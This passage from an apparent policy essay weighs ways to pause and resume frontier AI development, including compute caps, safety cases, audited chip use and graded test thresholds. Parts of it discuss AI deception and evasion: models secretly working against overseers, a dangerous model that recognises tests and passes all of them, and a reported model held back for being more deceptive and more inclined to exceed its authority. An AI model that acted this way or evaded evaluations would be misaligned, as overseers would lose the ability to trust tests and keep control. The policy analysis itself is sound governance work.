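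This objection is strong against a rule that covers only deployment, but OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, and Amodei's principle covers both training and security. A resumption condition also applies after companies have already stopped, so it doesn't depend on their stopping late. The worry about theft remains, and a condition would address it only if it included a security test.

Westover's other large objection, which applies to all of these proposals, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements and, with companies pressing to continue, to approve dangerous models. Companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". He adds that vague standards could let regulators favour some companies over others, and that pacing development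 by safety case might make the pause too long and let an adversary get ahead.

Westover would rather restrict what goes into AI research. His suggested stopgaps include keeping models out of AI research until they are six months old, keeping out every model made since January 2026, and capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can check all three without judging whether a model is safe.

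Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research could work. A company logs every job on its chips, classifies each as capability research or something else, and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. Their illustrative company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

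It matters a great deal whether the percentage is of a company's current computing power or of the amount it had at a fixed date. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 15% of it after two years is 2.4 times the company's total at the start. Westover gives the example of a cap at 10% of the computing power a company has at the end of 2026. At that growth rate, the cap would equal about 0.6% of the company's computing power two years later.

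Larsen and Dean count any job that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This stops a company from relabeling its best capability projects as safety work. But research on stopping agents from cheating often makes them more useful too, so it would have to compete with training runs for the same capped 15%. A company in a hurry would probably cut the oversight research first. A regulator could reserve part of that share for published work of this kind, but inspectors would then again have to judge which projects deserved it.

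Amodei prefers thresholds to caps. A cap treats a company with excellent oversight the same as one with none, so it gives neither a reason to improve. It would also limit research on harmless and dangerous models equally. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a middle course that would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks. Companies that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into serving customers or making automated research safer. Companies would keep working at full speed until there was a reason to slow down, which is what Westover objects to.

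In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that a well-run system based on each company's risk would be ideal, but that a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse it because judgements of risk are subjective. Lifland also supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, since he trusts companies less than governments to weigh the risks of the companies' own work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, he argues that nearly every way of pacing AI needs audited records of how companies use their chips. Otherwise, a company could prepare a sound safety case for one cluster and do forbidden work on another.

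Much of the dispute is therefore about what to do first. Governments can impose a cap before anyone has a good test, because a cap doesn't require proof of danger, but they would still need a way to decide when to lift it. Westover wants a science of risk assessment before countries build powerful AI again. Whoever decides that the science is ready will face the same uncertain evidence as his auditors.

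A government could combine the two by starting with a cap and raising it in steps as companies passed tests of their oversight. For example, a company might at first be allowed to use 15% of the computing power it had when the rule took effect for capability research, and 30% once its oversight method passed the larger test on its newest model. If the result was unclear, the cap would stay at 15%. The company would have a reason to keep improving its oversight, and a mistaken pass would speed up research without removing every limit at once. Companies could still game the tests, and those with large stocks of chips would have a lot to gain from each step.

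### Never resuming, or resuming too soon

How strict a test should be depends on how dangerous people thought the model was before the test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly working against its overseers, and the rule allows a restart once the chance is below 1%. If safe models always pass the test and dangerous ones pass half the time, a pass lowers the 20% to only about 11%. A single pass would be enough only if dangerous models passed no more than 4% of the time. Evaluators who started at 5% would accept a test that dangerous models passed 19% of the time. Two honest groups could therefore see the same result and disagree about whether to resume.

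Running more tests helps only if a model that fools one doesn't tend to fool the others. Five independent tests that each let through half the dangerous models would together let through about 3%. A dangerous model that can tell when it is being tested might pass all five.

This is why a demand for near certainty could keep a pause in force for decades, as Barnett feared. But companies might resume even if nobody could pass the test. In Gan's example of two countries, growing computing power makes an agreement too expensive to police after about 19 months. Companies would also have a strong interest in persuading governments to abandon a test they saw no prospect of passing. They would then restart with stored chips and without any conditions, so an impossible test could cause the sudden restart it was meant to prevent. The hardwired pause would slow such a restart, since companies would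 have to wait for new training chips.

A lenient test causes harm sooner. Companies that pass have official approval, so critics find it harder to ask for more, and researchers who might have improved the oversight method move on to other work. If the first model after the restart evades the method, people may find out only after they have relied on it.

Resuming too soon is harder to reverse than waiting too long. A government that waited too long can lower its standard next month, though it will have delayed benefits and perhaps lost some of its lead. A government that let companies resume too soon can order them to stop again, but that won't help if control has been permanently lost, and it can't take back a training method that has spread. This is a reason to lean towards strictness while the lead lasts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China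 is about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from during an American slowdown, so the lead might shrink by less than a month for each month that passes.

Evidence that a model is dangerous is often easier to get than evidence that one is safe. Mowshowitz, quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and more inclined to exceed its authority. That comparison didn't require proof that either model was safe. A rule that every new model must be at least as honest and as easy to monitor as the last would be simple to check and hard to dispute. However, a more capable model that deceives people as often as its predecessor can do more harm each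 time, so the standard would have to rise with capability, and someone would have to decide how fast.
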